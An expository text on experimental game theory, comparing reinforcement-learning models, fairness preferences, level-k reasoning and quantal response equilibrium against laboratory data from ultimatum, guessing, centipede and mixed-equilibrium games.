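The key factor is how much each side loses by holding out. The Israeli subjects' first two rounds of the ultimatum game show this. Demands are in tenths of the total, rounded to the nearest whole number, and the table's last column is each demand multiplied by the share of responders who accepted it.

| Demand | Times made | Times refused | Average earned |
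|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 17 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 7 | 5 | 2.6 |

A proposer who learns from payoffs will soon stop demanding 9 and drift towards 6, as the Israeli proposers did. Responders have much less reason to change. One who refuses a demand of 9 gives up only 1, so accepting it adds little to the propensity to accept. And once proposers stop making high demands, responders get no more experience with them. A responder who would accept a demand of 9 and one who would refuse anything above 5 both earn 5 from an even split, so even splits don't teach the second responder to accept higher demands.

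Slovenian proposers would also have gained by asking for more. Demands of 6 earned them 5.0 on average and demands of 5 only 4.0, though they made just 12 demands of 6. But 60 percent of their early demands were for 5. Under the rule, an action's propensity grows mainly when the player uses it, so a popular action that earns a fairly good payoff can stay popular even if a rarely tried one earns more. In simulations with experimentation, Slovenian proposers were still demanding 5 more than half the time after 100 rounds. Players who had calculated a best reply to the responders' refusal rates would have switched at once.

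In the best-shot game, the first player risks little by providing nothing. Providing four units earns the first player 42 cents if the second player provides none, while providing nothing earns $3.70 if the second player provides four. If the second player otherwise provides nothing, the first player does better by providing nothing as long as the second player responds with four units more than 11 percent of the time. In the ultimatum game, demanding 9 must be accepted more than 56 percent of the time to do better than an even split that is sure to be accepted. First players in the best-shot game can therefore keep seeking the lopsided outcome through many refusals, which gives second players many chances to learn to accept it.

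In the market game, a buyer who holds out for a low price loses to someone else. A losing bid earns nothing and adds nothing to the buyer's propensity to repeat it, so only winning prices are reinforced, and these rise until they reach the maximum. Roth and Erev had to extend their learning rule for this game because subjects saw the winning price. Each simulated buyer received a share of the winner's profit as reinforcement for that price, even without having bid it, and so also learned from someone else's payoff.

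### How close the match is

Roth and Erev considered their simulations close to the observed behavior even after only the ten rounds that subjects actually played. The learning rule predicts the direction of change better than its speed. In the best-shot game with known payoffs, every first player in the laboratory was providing nothing by round 10, but simulated first players did so only about 80 percent of the time. Simulated buyers were also well behind real ones, bidding the top price between 8 and 38 percent of the time in round 10, depending on the country. When subjects in the best-shot game knew only their own payoffs, the equilibrium was still the most common outcome by round 10. In the simulations, second players facing a first player who provided nothing chose the equilibrium response of four units less than a fifth of the time. The real subjects were evidently doing something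 more than the rule describes.

The simulations also fit Japan less well. By round 10, the most common demand was above 5 in only about one in seven Japanese simulations. Rounding hides part of the shift among the real subjects, though, because it turns a demand of 550 into a 5.

A more basic limitation is that the rule takes people's first choices as given. In the best-shot game, 59 percent of early first movers chose to provide nothing when subjects knew each other's payoffs, compared with 33 percent when they did not, after choices were rounded to fit the simplified game. When Roth and Erev started the same rule from these two proportions, the better-informed group approached equilibrium faster, as it did in the laboratory. They suggested that knowing the payoffs may mainly affect how people begin, and that they adapt in much the same way afterwards. If so, deduction still matters, because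 a first player who can see the partner's payoffs can work out that the partner will provide four units if the first player provides nothing, and no learning rule explains that inference.

Roth and Erev also did not estimate their model's parameters or compare its predictions with a rival model's on new data. Three games are a small sample, and in 1998 Erev and Roth tested the learning rule on a harder set of games, whose only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.

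### Prediction before the limit

Most theorists who study learning ask where a rule leads as the number of rounds goes to infinity, which Roth and Erev thought was often the wrong question. The ultimatum game shows why. With the cutoff, the simulations could settle permanently on almost any outcome. In one, the proposer ended up always demanding 6 although the responder would nearly always have accepted 8, an outcome that is not even a Nash equilibrium. With experimentation and forgetting, all five of the longest simulations reached the subgame-perfect demand of 9. A theorist who looked only at the limit would treat the two versions as fundamentally different models.

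Yet the different versions behaved much alike for thousands of rounds. With forgetting, 8 was still the most common demand in most simulations after 100,000 rounds, and reaching 9 took about a million. At one round a minute, that is almost two years of nonstop play. Roth and Erev used "intermediate term" to mean the period that begins when learning slows. In their simulations, it started after tens of rounds and could last for thousands, or even hundreds of thousands.

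Roth and Erev gave two reasons for preferring predictions about this period. First, games outside the laboratory rarely stay the same for long. None of the yearly labour markets Roth had studied went more than fifty years without a change so large that participants were effectively in a new game. Second, every model leaves something out. Fast learning can swamp small influences that the modeller has ignored, but once learning has almost stopped, those influences may determine where play goes next. They compared learning to erosion, which may eventually turn every coast into a beach, but if it is slow enough, volcanoes and sediment will change the coast first.

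A learning model is easier to test because it has to be right about the rounds that people play. It is also less general. Its prediction for round 100 depends on how people start, so a researcher needs data from the first rounds before predicting the later ones, whereas equilibrium analysis needs only the rules and the payoffs.

### Fairness as a rival explanation

A more obvious explanation for ultimatum play is that people dislike unfair offers and will give up money to refuse them. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) formalized this in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. A player who earns x when the partner earns a larger amount y has utility x − α(y − x), where α measures how much the player dislikes being behind. (A second parameter covers the milder dislike of being ahead.) A responder offered 1 out of 10 gets 1 − 8α from accepting and 0 from refusing, so refuses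 if α is above one eighth. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC: A Theory of Equity, Reciprocity, and Competition*, proposed a similar model in which people care about their own earnings and their share of the total.

On this view, only the assumed preferences are wrong. In *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, Costa-Gomes and Zauner explained the main features of the four-country data by letting each player's utility depend on both players' earnings and on some uncertainty about payoffs. They found that responders in every country attached, on average, a negative value to the proposer's earnings.

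Fairness is also compatible with the market results. A buyer who hates to see the seller take everything cannot prevent it by bidding low, because another buyer will bid high. Fehr and Schmidt proved that with two or more buyers, the price rises to the maximum however much the buyers dislike inequality. *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998) cites several experiments in which competitive markets converged to equilibrium even though one side took the whole income. Results from the market game therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

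The best-shot game is harder to explain with a theory based only on how unequal the outcome is. If the first player provides nothing, a second player who provides three units instead of four gives up 3 cents and reduces the gap between them by 82 cents. Anyone who provides four must therefore have an α below 0.04, and would also accept a tenth of the total in the ultimatum game. To fit ultimatum data, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of people have an α of zero and that everyone else has one of at least 0.5. If so, 70 percent of second players should provide nothing when the first player provides nothing. In the first two rounds with known payoffs, only about 16 percent did, although that figure comes from fewer than ten cases.

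Prasnikar and Roth's comparison of two information conditions also supports learning from experience. Subjects who knew only their own payoffs could not tell that the outcome was lopsided. If a dislike of inequality were causing the resistance, these subjects should have resisted less and moved towards equilibrium faster, but they moved more slowly than subjects in the other condition.

A defender of the fairness explanation can answer that people judge an offer partly by the alternatives. An ultimatum proposer who demands 9 could have proposed an even split. The first player in the best-shot game has no such option, since providing four units reverses the inequality, and if both players provide, one of them wastes money. Experimenters have since found that the options a person passes over affect how fair others consider the choice. This answer is plausible, but it requires a more complex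 theory than the simple formula, which depends only on final earnings.

The learning account is weakest at explaining how responders behave in the ultimatum game. A responder who has just heard the offer knows what accepting and refusing would each pay, so it is hard to see what is left to learn. Money alone cannot explain why inexperienced people turn down a tenth of the total when they will never meet the proposer again. Roth and Erev's rule is not meant to explain these early refusals, since it takes them from the data. A supporter of learning can reply that people bring habits from ordinary life, where refusing a bad deal often leads to a better one next time, and that these habits fade slowly because refusing a small offer costs so little.

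Both accounts can be partly right. Fairness may explain why responders refuse low offers at the start, while learning explains how proposers adjust to those refusals. The Israeli proposers' move from demanding 5 to demanding 6 fits this combination well. An even split was fairer, but demanding 6 paid better, and proposers shifted towards it with experience.

The accounts differ on whether responders change their behavior. Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, varied the stakes by a factor of 25 in the Slovak Republic. Responders refused less often when the stakes were higher, and proposers in the high-stakes games gradually offered less as they gained experience. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the stakes cannot affect whether a responder refuses, because multiplying every payoff by 25 leaves the sign of 1 − 8α unchanged. But the lower refusal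 rate does not establish that responders learn, since someone may value fairness and still be unwilling to pay a large sum for it.

A cleaner test would hold the stakes constant and give some responders many more low offers than others. If refusals come from a stable dislike of unfairness, the extra practice should make no difference. The basic learning rule predicts that acceptance will rise steadily with practice. A responder who starts with propensities of 5 to accept and 5 to refuse a demand of 9, and who earns 1 from each acceptance, should accept about 68 percent of the time after ten such demands and 78 percent after twenty. Ordinary ultimatum experiments provide little of this practice. In the first two Israeli rounds, only 7 of the 60 demands were close to 9. At that rate, a responder would see about one such demand in ten rounds.

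## The case for limited reasoning and noisy choice

Roth and Erev's learning rule takes people's first choices as given. Other models are meant to explain those choices. In some, people think about what their opponents will do but stop after a step or two. In others, people compare their options imprecisely and sometimes pick the worse one. Neither limit depends on past rounds, so these models can predict how people will play a game they have never played before.

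### A few steps of reasoning

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and nobody has a reason to pick a higher number. If everyone sees this, the average cannot exceed 66.7 and the target cannot exceed 44.4. Repeating the argument indefinitely leaves only 0, the game's unique Nash equilibrium.

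In level-k reasoning, a player assumes that the others think exactly one step less than they do, and responds accordingly. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to do this and picks two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects the others to be level-1 players and picks 22.2, a level-3 player picks 14.8, and so on towards 0.

In 2004 Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed a variant, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects opponents to be a mixture of all the lower levels. The number of reasoning steps per player follows a Poisson distribution, whose average is the model's only parameter. If the average is 1.5, there are three level-1 players for every two level-0 players. A level-2 player therefore expects an average guess of 40 and picks 26.7. A level-3 player picks 23.9, well above the 14.8 of the level-k model,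 because they expect some opponents to be at levels 0 and 1 rather than all at level 2.

### What people guess

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 students. Each group played four rounds. The target was two thirds of the average for 67 students, half for 48, and four thirds for 51. The winner of each round received 20 German marks, about $13, and the others received nothing. After every round, the students saw all the chosen numbers, the average and the target on a blackboard.

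When the target was two thirds of the average, first-round guesses averaged 36.7. Nobody chose 0 in these groups or in those with a target of one half. Nearly half of the guesses were close to the numbers one or two steps down from 50, and few fell between those two numbers. Only 6 to 10 percent of guesses in any condition were three or more steps down from 50.

The groups with a target of four thirds of the average help rule out the idea that students were starting the equilibrium argument and stopping early. That argument starts from 100 and eliminates no guesses when the target is above the average. Students still responded to the target, and their median guess was 66, about one step up from 50.

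With a target of two thirds, the best guess in the first round was about 25, so a student who chose the equilibrium would almost certainly have lost. A guess of 22 therefore does not show how well someone can reason, because it may come from a person who can manage only two steps of reasoning or from one who understands the whole argument but doubts that the others do.

Guesses then fell quickly. In one group with a target of two thirds, the median fell from 35 to 17, then 9, then 3. To find out whether students were reasoning more deeply, Nagel counted steps down from the previous round's average instead of from 50. If that average was 36, one step gives 24 and two steps give 16. By this measure, two steps remained the most common depth in the pooled data for every later round. With a target of two thirds, the shares at two steps were 31, 46 and 48 percent. Guesses kept falling mainly because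 students started from a lower number each round.

Nagel explained the later rounds with learning-direction theory, which also underlies impulse balance equilibrium. The theory treats each guess as a multiple of the previous average. After losing, a player compares that multiple with the one that would have won and moves towards it. In the groups with targets below the average, 73 percent of changes went in the predicted direction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random choices could fit the theory about as often. Suppose players ignored the results and drew a new multiple at random each round from the same distribution, with half of the multiples too high and half too low. A multiple that was too high would usually be followed by a lower one, and vice versa, so 75 percent of changes would fit the theory by chance.

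### Learning which rule works

Stahl (1996), in *Boundedly Rational Rule Learning in a Guessing Game*, used the same data but reached a different conclusion about depth of reasoning. He analysed the 115 students whose target was below the average and applied the law of effect to rules of reasoning instead of numbers. In his model, a player can repeat the previous average or go one, two or three steps below it. Each player starts out favouring one rule. After every round, players become more likely to use rules that would have come close to the winning number, including rules they did not use.

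Stahl estimated that 42 percent of students initially favoured no steps of reasoning, 21 percent one step, 28 percent two and 4 percent three, while the rest chose at random throughout. In one group, a student who initially favoured no steps had an 89 percent chance of using that rule in the first round and a 9 percent chance in the fourth. Over the same rounds, the student's chance of using two steps rose from 4 to 80 percent.

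On this account, depth of reasoning did increase, but two steps stayed the most common depth because that rule kept doing well while students who had started lower caught up. Nagel's own counts fit this reading. With a target of two thirds, and leaving out guesses above the previous average, the share of guesses within one step of that average fell from 36 percent in the second round to 13 percent in the fourth. The share at three steps rose from 12 to 25 percent.

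Stahl compared models by their log-likelihood, which is higher when a model makes the observed choices more probable. Each additional point means the model makes those choices about 2.7 times as probable. His rule-learning model scored 301.9. A version in which students never learned which rules worked scored 263.2, and his quantitative version of Nagel's theory scored 267.7. These are large gaps, but Stahl fitted the models to the same choices he used to score them, and each student made only four. The comparison with Nagel's theory also depends on how he extended it, because the original predicted the direction of each change but not its size.

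In Stahl's simulations of the fitted model, students who initially favoured two steps of reasoning won more prizes on average over four rounds (0.37) than those who favoured three (0.21).

### Noisy choice

Harrison's flat-payoff criticism was that deviations from equilibrium matter less when they barely reduce a player's payoff. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) built a similar idea into the theory. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff, and each player takes the others' mistakes into account.

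The usual version is the logit form. If two actions have expected payoffs π₁ and π₂, a player chooses the first with probability

1/(1 + e^(−λ(π₁ − π₂))).

The parameter λ (lambda) is called precision. When λ is 0, the player chooses each action with equal probability, and as λ grows, the choice approaches a best reply. Expected payoffs depend on how opponents play, and in equilibrium, players' beliefs about their opponents match the opponents' actual, error-prone choices.

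In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 0.5, defecting earns 0.5 more whatever the partner does. The probability of cooperating is therefore 1/(1 + e^(0.5λ)), which is 27 percent when λ is 2 and 5 percent when λ is 6.

A model with adjustable errors could be too flexible to test. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that QRE can fit any pattern of choices in a single game if errors may have a different distribution for each action or be correlated across actions. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) answer that researchers almost always assume independent errors with the same distribution for every action, which makes the theory testable.

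Under that assumption, a player with two actions cannot choose the worse one more than half the time. For example, cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma cannot exceed 50 percent, and ultimatum responders who care only about money cannot refuse more than half of all positive offers. In the first two Israeli rounds, responders refused five of the seven demands for about nine tenths of the total. Seven cases are few, but they suggest that noise alone does not explain refusals.

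In the formula, multiplying every payoff by 20 has the same effect as multiplying the precision parameter λ by 20, so higher stakes should sharply reduce errors. In the auctions that Cox and colleagues discussed, a 20-fold increase in payoffs did not bring bids closer to the risk-neutral prediction, which is hard to explain if the high bids were mostly mistakes.

### The centipede game

Small errors can have large effects when players move in turn. In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger of two pots of money, which ends the game, or pass. Passing doubles both pots and gives the other player a chance to take the larger one. The table shows the payoffs in a four-move version and the probability of taking at each move for three values of λ.

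| Move | Who decides | If that player takes: first player, second player | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | $0.40, $0.10 | 30% | 27% | 85% |
| 2 | Second player | $0.20, $0.80 | 28% | 60% | 98% |
| 3 | First player | $1.60, $0.40 | 46% | 91% | 100% |
| 4 | Second player | $0.80, $3.20 | 83% | 99% | 100% |

If both players always pass, the first gets $6.40 and the second $1.60. The second player does better by taking $3.20 at the last move. The first player should foresee this and take at move 3, so the second player should take at move 2. By backward induction, the first player should therefore take 40 cents at move 1.

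People rarely take the money at the first move of the centipede game. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had students play the game for money against changing opponents. Only one of 138 students took the money at every opportunity, according to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*. Goeree and colleagues put the rate of taking at the first move below 10 percent.

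McKelvey and Palfrey first explained this with a reputation model like that of Kreps and colleagues. If a few people are altruists who always pass, selfish players have reason to pass early too and take the money later. A second set of experiments tested this explanation. The two pots started equal, and each pass moved money from one to the other without increasing the total. Altruists then had no reason to pass, yet Engineering & Science reports that more than half the games continued beyond the first move.

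QRE can explain early passing without assuming that some players are altruists. With λ = 3, the second player almost always takes at move 4, and the first player usually takes at move 3. But the second player gains only about 14 cents on average by taking at move 2 instead of passing, and so often passes. Because the first player expects these mistakes, passing at move 1 is worth about 73 cents to them, compared with 40 cents for taking. This is why the first player takes slightly less often when λ is 3 than when it is 1, although play is close to the equilibrium at very high λ.

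The students' play also changed with practice. Westveld and Hoff (2018), in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, analysed 281 four-move games played by 58 of them. On average, games ended 0.067 moves earlier with each game the students played, so their tenth games ended about 0.6 moves earlier than their first. None of 1,000 random reorderings of the games produced as steep a downward trend. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) again found play unravelling towards the subgame-perfect equilibrium over repeated rounds.

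Westveld and Hoff then let precision grow by a constant percentage from one game to the next, which raised the log-likelihood from −424.9 to −417.8. A model with constant precision and a few altruists did better, at −402.5. The log-likelihood reached −380.2 when they let precision grow and also gave the two roles different starting values.

The average estimates make second players much less precise than first players, which gives first players a good reason to pass. With these estimates, the formulas imply that first players take at move 1 in 6 percent of first games and 9 percent of tenth games. Second players who reach move 2 take there in 27 percent of first games and 48 percent of tenth games, so most of the movement towards equilibrium comes after the first move. The evidence that each student learned is less clear than the group trend. When the model allowed each student a separate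 trend, precision appeared to grow for 22 of the 29 first players but only 13 of the 29 second players.

### Predicting play in unfamiliar games

Players can both reason in a limited way and choose noisily. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compares the out-of-sample predictions of five models of such behaviour with those of a model based on Nash equilibrium, using data from ten studies of two-player games.

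Nash equilibrium predicted less well than the behavioural models. Quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson had proposed in 1994, was the most accurate of the five on the pooled data and the best or nearly the best on each separate dataset. Its players take zero, one or two steps of reasoning, and those who take at least one make logit errors, which are less likely when they would lose more payoff. Wright and Leyton-Brown concluded that limited reasoning and these payoff-sensitive errors are distinct phenomena, since a model with both predicted better than models with only one.

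The model predicted choices well, but this did not show that it described people's thinking correctly. Some of the estimates made little sense given what its five parameters were supposed to represent. A version with only two parameters predicted new choices even better.

The data also contradicted a standard recommendation for the cognitive hierarchy model. Camerer, Ho and Chong had suggested an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, but Wright and Leyton-Brown put it between 0.51 and 0.59. An average of 0.55 would mean that 58 percent of people choose completely at random. This may be partly because the model has no other source of error, so careless reasoners have to be counted as people who do not reason at all.

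These successes support an approach that many researchers accept, which is to use reasoning models for the first round and learning models for later ones. For example, one step of reasoning would explain why subjects who knew both players' payoffs started closer to equilibrium in the best-shot game. Roth and Erev's learning rule does not explain that difference, so they had to take it from the data.

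Models of limited reasoning still need an assumption about how the simplest players behave. In the guessing game, random guesses averaging 50 are a natural starting point. The starting point is much less obvious in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the value of cooperating depends on beliefs about the partner's plan for later rounds.

### Growing precision or learning?

The division of labour becomes less clear if a static model's parameters can change between rounds. Cooperation in Dal Bó's one-shot games fell from 26 to 5 percent over ten matches. In the earlier example with g = l = 0.5, increasing λ from about 2 to 6 would produce almost the same fall. A researcher who estimates λ separately for every round can reproduce such a decline without explaining it or predicting the next round.

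A model in which precision grows at a fixed rate predicts how play will change, but only from the number of games played. Suppose one first player in the centipede game has met three opponents who passed at move 2, and another has met three who took. In the version of Westveld and Hoff's model without individual differences, both have the same chance of passing in the fourth game. A learning model predicts that the player whose opponents passed will be more willing to pass, because passing has paid off and opponents have cooperated. To separate the two accounts, a researcher has to test whether a player's own history improves predictions from a model that already includes the number of games and lasting differences between players.

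Learning models do not always fit the data best. In their 1996 analysis of centipede games, which Haile and colleagues quote, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey reported that QRE fitted better than the learning model they tried. That result counts only against the learning rule they tested, and people might learn in other ways.

The guessing game provides some evidence that history matters. Nagel found that by the fourth round, two steps of reasoning were still most common in four of the seven groups with targets below the average. In the other three, three steps had become most common or tied for most common. All seven groups had played the same number of rounds, so that number cannot explain the difference. Stahl's model can, because its players move towards three steps only if that rule has recently done well in their group.

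## Do players randomise as equilibrium says?

People may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because they are generous, are protecting a reputation, or have not reasoned back from the last round. Constant-sum games largely rule out the first two explanations, because one player can gain only what the other loses.

Repeating a two-player constant-sum game doesn't add cooperative equilibria. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that each player in such a game has a strategy, often a mixed one, that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does, and that the two guaranteed results add up to the whole prize. Promises and threats about later rounds therefore can't improve on those results for either player. Theorists call such a strategy a minimax strategy, and in constant-sum games it is also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

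When each player has two actions and the only equilibrium is mixed, the theory predicts the share of rounds in which each player will take the first action. It also predicts that choices will follow no pattern, because an opponent could exploit one.

### Calculating a mixed equilibrium

Game 31 in the experiment by Erev and colleagues shows how the calculation works. The table gives player 1's chance of winning the 4 cents in a round, which otherwise go to player 2.

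| | Player 2 takes A | Player 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 takes A** | 77% | 35% |
| **Player 1 takes B** | 8% | 48% |

No pair of fixed actions is stable. If both players take A, player 2 does better by switching to B. Player 1 should then switch to B as well, after which player 2 does better by returning to A, and player 1 should follow. Any equilibrium must therefore be mixed, and a player is willing to mix only if both actions give the same expected payoff.

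Let q be the probability that player 2 takes A. Player 1 then wins with probability 0.77q + 0.35(1 − q) by taking A and 0.08q + 0.48(1 − q) by taking B. Player 1 is indifferent when 0.82q = 0.13, so q is about 0.16. Now let p be the probability that player 1 takes A. Player 1 wins with probability 0.77p + 0.08(1 − p) if player 2 takes A and 0.35p + 0.48(1 − p) if player 2 takes B. Player 2 is indifferent when 0.82p = 0.40, so p is about 0.49. In equilibrium player 1 wins about 42 percent of rounds.

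Nine pairs played this game for 500 rounds. In the last 100, player 1 took A 63 percent of the time on average and player 2 took it 31 percent of the time, compared with predictions of 49 and 16 percent. The players had not moved closer to the predictions with practice. In the first 100 rounds, the averages were 59 and 31 percent.

Player 2's equilibrium share depends only on player 1's payoffs, because it is the share that makes player 1 indifferent. If player 1 is playing the equilibrium mix, player 2 earns the same from any mix and has no positive reason to choose 16 percent, which helps to explain the gap.

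When play is out of equilibrium, players can gain by changing how often they take each action, but the change may not bring them closer to equilibrium. Against opponents who take A 31 percent of the time, player 1 wins 48 percent of rounds with A and 36 percent with B. Player 1 should therefore take A even more often, which is further from equilibrium. Against opponents who take A 63 percent of the time, player 2 wins 60 percent of rounds with B and 49 percent with A, and so should take B more often, which is closer to equilibrium. Compared with always taking the better action against those average rates, player 1 gives up only about 18 cents per 100 rounds and player 2 about 14.

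### The argument over O'Neill's game

Psychologists tested games like this one in the 1950s and 1960s, and equilibrium predicted play poorly. Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, quote Barry O'Neill's remark that by the mid-1960s the theory had so little support that laboratory tests almost ceased. O'Neill's 1987 experiment revived them with a cleaner design. Earlier experimenters had to assume that players valued each extra unit of money equally. Each round of O'Neill's game ends in a win or a loss of a fixed amount, so the equilibrium is the same for anyone who prefers winning.

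Each player holds an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and plays one card. The first player wins if both play the joker or if they play two different number cards, counting the ace as a number. The second player wins otherwise. Suppose the second player plays the joker with probability j and the three number cards equally often. The first player's joker then wins with probability j, and any number card wins with probability 2(1 − j)/3. The two probabilities are equal when j is 0.4, and the same calculation for the first player's joker gives 0.4. In equilibrium, both play the joker 40 percent of the time and each number card 20 percent of the time, and the first player wins 40 percent of rounds.

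Twenty-five pairs played 105 rounds each, and their average behaviour came close to these figures. However, averages can come close even when players don't follow the equilibrium. If everyone had picked cards with equal probability, the first player would still have won 44 percent of rounds. Averages also hide differences between people, since someone who plays the joker too often cancels out someone who plays it too rarely.

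Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, therefore looked at the sequences of choices. They found strong serial correlation, so a player's earlier choices helped to predict later ones. Several players also responded to their opponents' past moves, which would be pointless against an opponent who was randomising. Brown and Rosenthal concluded that the players themselves had rejected minimax as a model of their opponents. They found no evidence that play moved closer to equilibrium with experience.

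O'Neill (1991), in *Comments on Brown and Rosenthal's Reexamination*, defended equilibrium as a close approximation, a different claim from the one Brown and Rosenthal had rejected. Equilibrium predicted well how often O'Neill's subjects as a group would play the joker, but it was wrong about how each of them chose. Looking for patterns in an opponent's past moves is a kind of learning from experience that the equilibrium account leaves out.

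A later experiment with the same game separates the two claims more clearly. Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, had students at the University of Tokyo play either alone or in teams of two who could talk to each other. In both conditions, every combination of cards came up within one or two percentage points of its predicted frequency. In equilibrium, players also win equally often with each card. Teams did, but people playing alone did not, and some in the second role repeatedly lost by playing the joker when their opponent also played it. The teams' choices were, however, serially correlated. Discussion apparently helped people notice that they kept losing in the same way, but they did not learn to randomise.

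### Higher stakes

If small losses explain the deviations, higher pay should reduce them. Mookherjee and Sopher (1997), in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, tested this at the Delhi School of Economics with master's students who had not studied game theory. Ten fixed pairs played each of four games for 40 rounds. A win paid 5 rupees in two of the games and 10 in the other two. The students earned about 150 rupees on average, roughly a quarter of the cost of a month's room and board in a student dormitory. They had three to five minutes between rounds to study the record of past play.

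Mookherjee and Sopher also varied how complicated the game was. Each player had four actions in one version and six in the other, where three actions replaced one of the original four. The equilibrium was essentially the same in both. A player should take the first action three eighths of the time, the second a quarter of the time, and the third (or its three replacements together) three eighths of the time. The last action was never worth taking, since another always did at least as well.

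Play differed substantially from equilibrium in all four games. Doubling the stakes made no material difference, although it should have changed play noticeably if the deviations were the payoff-sensitive errors of quantal response equilibrium. The number of actions did make a difference, which suggests that the difficulty of the game mattered more than a lack of effort. The test is not decisive, because the doubled stakes may still have been small and 40 rounds gave players little time to learn.

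With one exception, the model that best described how play changed had players favour the actions that had earned the most on average so far. Early results influenced choices until the end. But the strength of these effects varied from game to game with no clear pattern, so the model's parameters have to be estimated afresh for each game, and it cannot predict play in a new game.

### Predicting one experiment from the others

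Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, tackled that problem directly. They collected every experiment they could find in which people played a game with a unique mixed equilibrium for at least 100 rounds, and added one of their own. This gave them twelve games:

- Four came from Patrick Suppes and Richard Atkinson's 1960 experiments, and Erev and Roth had ten new pairs play one of these for 500 rounds, which made a fifth.
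- One came from a 1965 experiment by David Malcolm and Bernhardt Lieberman, in which nine pairs played for chips that they later exchanged for money.
- O'Neill's card game was the seventh.
- Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel supplied two games with five actions per player.
- Jack Ochs supplied three, in which players announced how often they would take each action over the next ten rounds.

The conditions varied widely. Some of Suppes and Atkinson's subjects, for example, did not know the payoffs.

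Erev and Roth left out one experiment, estimated a learning model's parameters from the others, and then simulated the one they had left out. The simplest version of the model was the reinforcement rule from Roth and Erev's study of bargaining. It gave every action the same starting propensity, and its only free parameter was the total size of those propensities. It predicted play better than equilibrium, which has no parameters to estimate. Predictions improved further when they added forgetting and experimentation, or replaced the rule with a noisy form of fictitious play.

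These results do not show that people choose at random, even though the reinforcement rule assumes they do. Sarin and Vahid (1999), in their own *Predicting How People Play Games*, used the same data to test a model in which players always take the action they currently rate highest. After each round, they move that action's rating part of the way towards the payoff it has just earned. An action that earns less than its rating is soon rated below another, so players keep switching actions without randomising. The model did at least as well as the one-parameter reinforcement rule.

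We also can't tell from the twelve games how large the advantage of learning usually is. Equilibrium predictions were much less accurate in the games some experimenters chose than in the games others chose, so their average error depended on whose experiments were in the collection.

### Forty games drawn at random

In their 2007 study, Erev, Roth and two colleagues generated games at random instead of choosing them. For each game they drew four winning probabilities, with every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, and kept the game if its only equilibrium was mixed. One pair played each of the first 30 games. Nine pairs played each of the other ten, three in each of Boston, Haifa and Pittsburgh. The two players in each of the 120 pairs played each other for 500 rounds.

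The table gives the equivalent number of observations (ENO) that Erev and colleagues calculated for each model on the ten games. A model's ENO is the number of pairs of players one would have to watch to predict a new pair's play as well as the model does.

| Model | All 500 rounds | First 100 | Last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 37.4 | 12.7 |
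| Normalised reinforcement learning | 14.0 | 37.8 | 25.2 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 8.9 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Normalised fictitious play | 13.6 | 7.1 | 107.1 |
| Experience-weighted attraction | 8.7 | 7.0 | 15.4 |
| Impulse balance equilibrium | 6.8 | 4.7 | 31.1 |

The reinforcement model in this study keeps a running average of each action's payoff, rather than a total, and uses a logit rule to turn the averages into choice probabilities. Stochastic fictitious play also updates the value of the action the player did not take, using the payoff it would have earned. The normalised versions make choices noisier when payoffs have varied more.

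In the first 100 rounds, watching a single pair play the game predicts the next pair's play better than equilibrium does. In the last 100, equilibrium predicts better than watching one pair but worse than watching two. The reinforcement models predict the first 100 rounds as well as the average of 37 observed pairs would, even though Erev and colleagues had fitted them only to the other 30 games.

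A forecaster can also use ENO to combine a model's forecast with one based on data. If the errors of the two forecasts are unrelated, a forecaster who has watched m pairs should give the model a weight of ENO/(ENO + m). For a forecaster who has watched nine pairs play the first 100 rounds, that weight is about 80 percent if the model is the reinforcement model and 8 percent if it is equilibrium.

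Small differences in error produce the large differences in ENO among the learning models, because ENO becomes very sensitive when a model's mean squared error is close to the variance between pairs. In the last 100 rounds, that variance is 0.0384 and the error of normalised fictitious play is 0.0387. If that error were 0.001 higher, the model's ENO would drop from 107 to about 28. The learning models' errors all lie between 0.0387 and 0.0414, well below equilibrium's 0.0666.

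Parameters from other settings also did well. Normalised fictitious play had an ENO of 9.9 over the 500 rounds even with values that earlier researchers had estimated from individual decisions made without an opponent.

### Close to an even split

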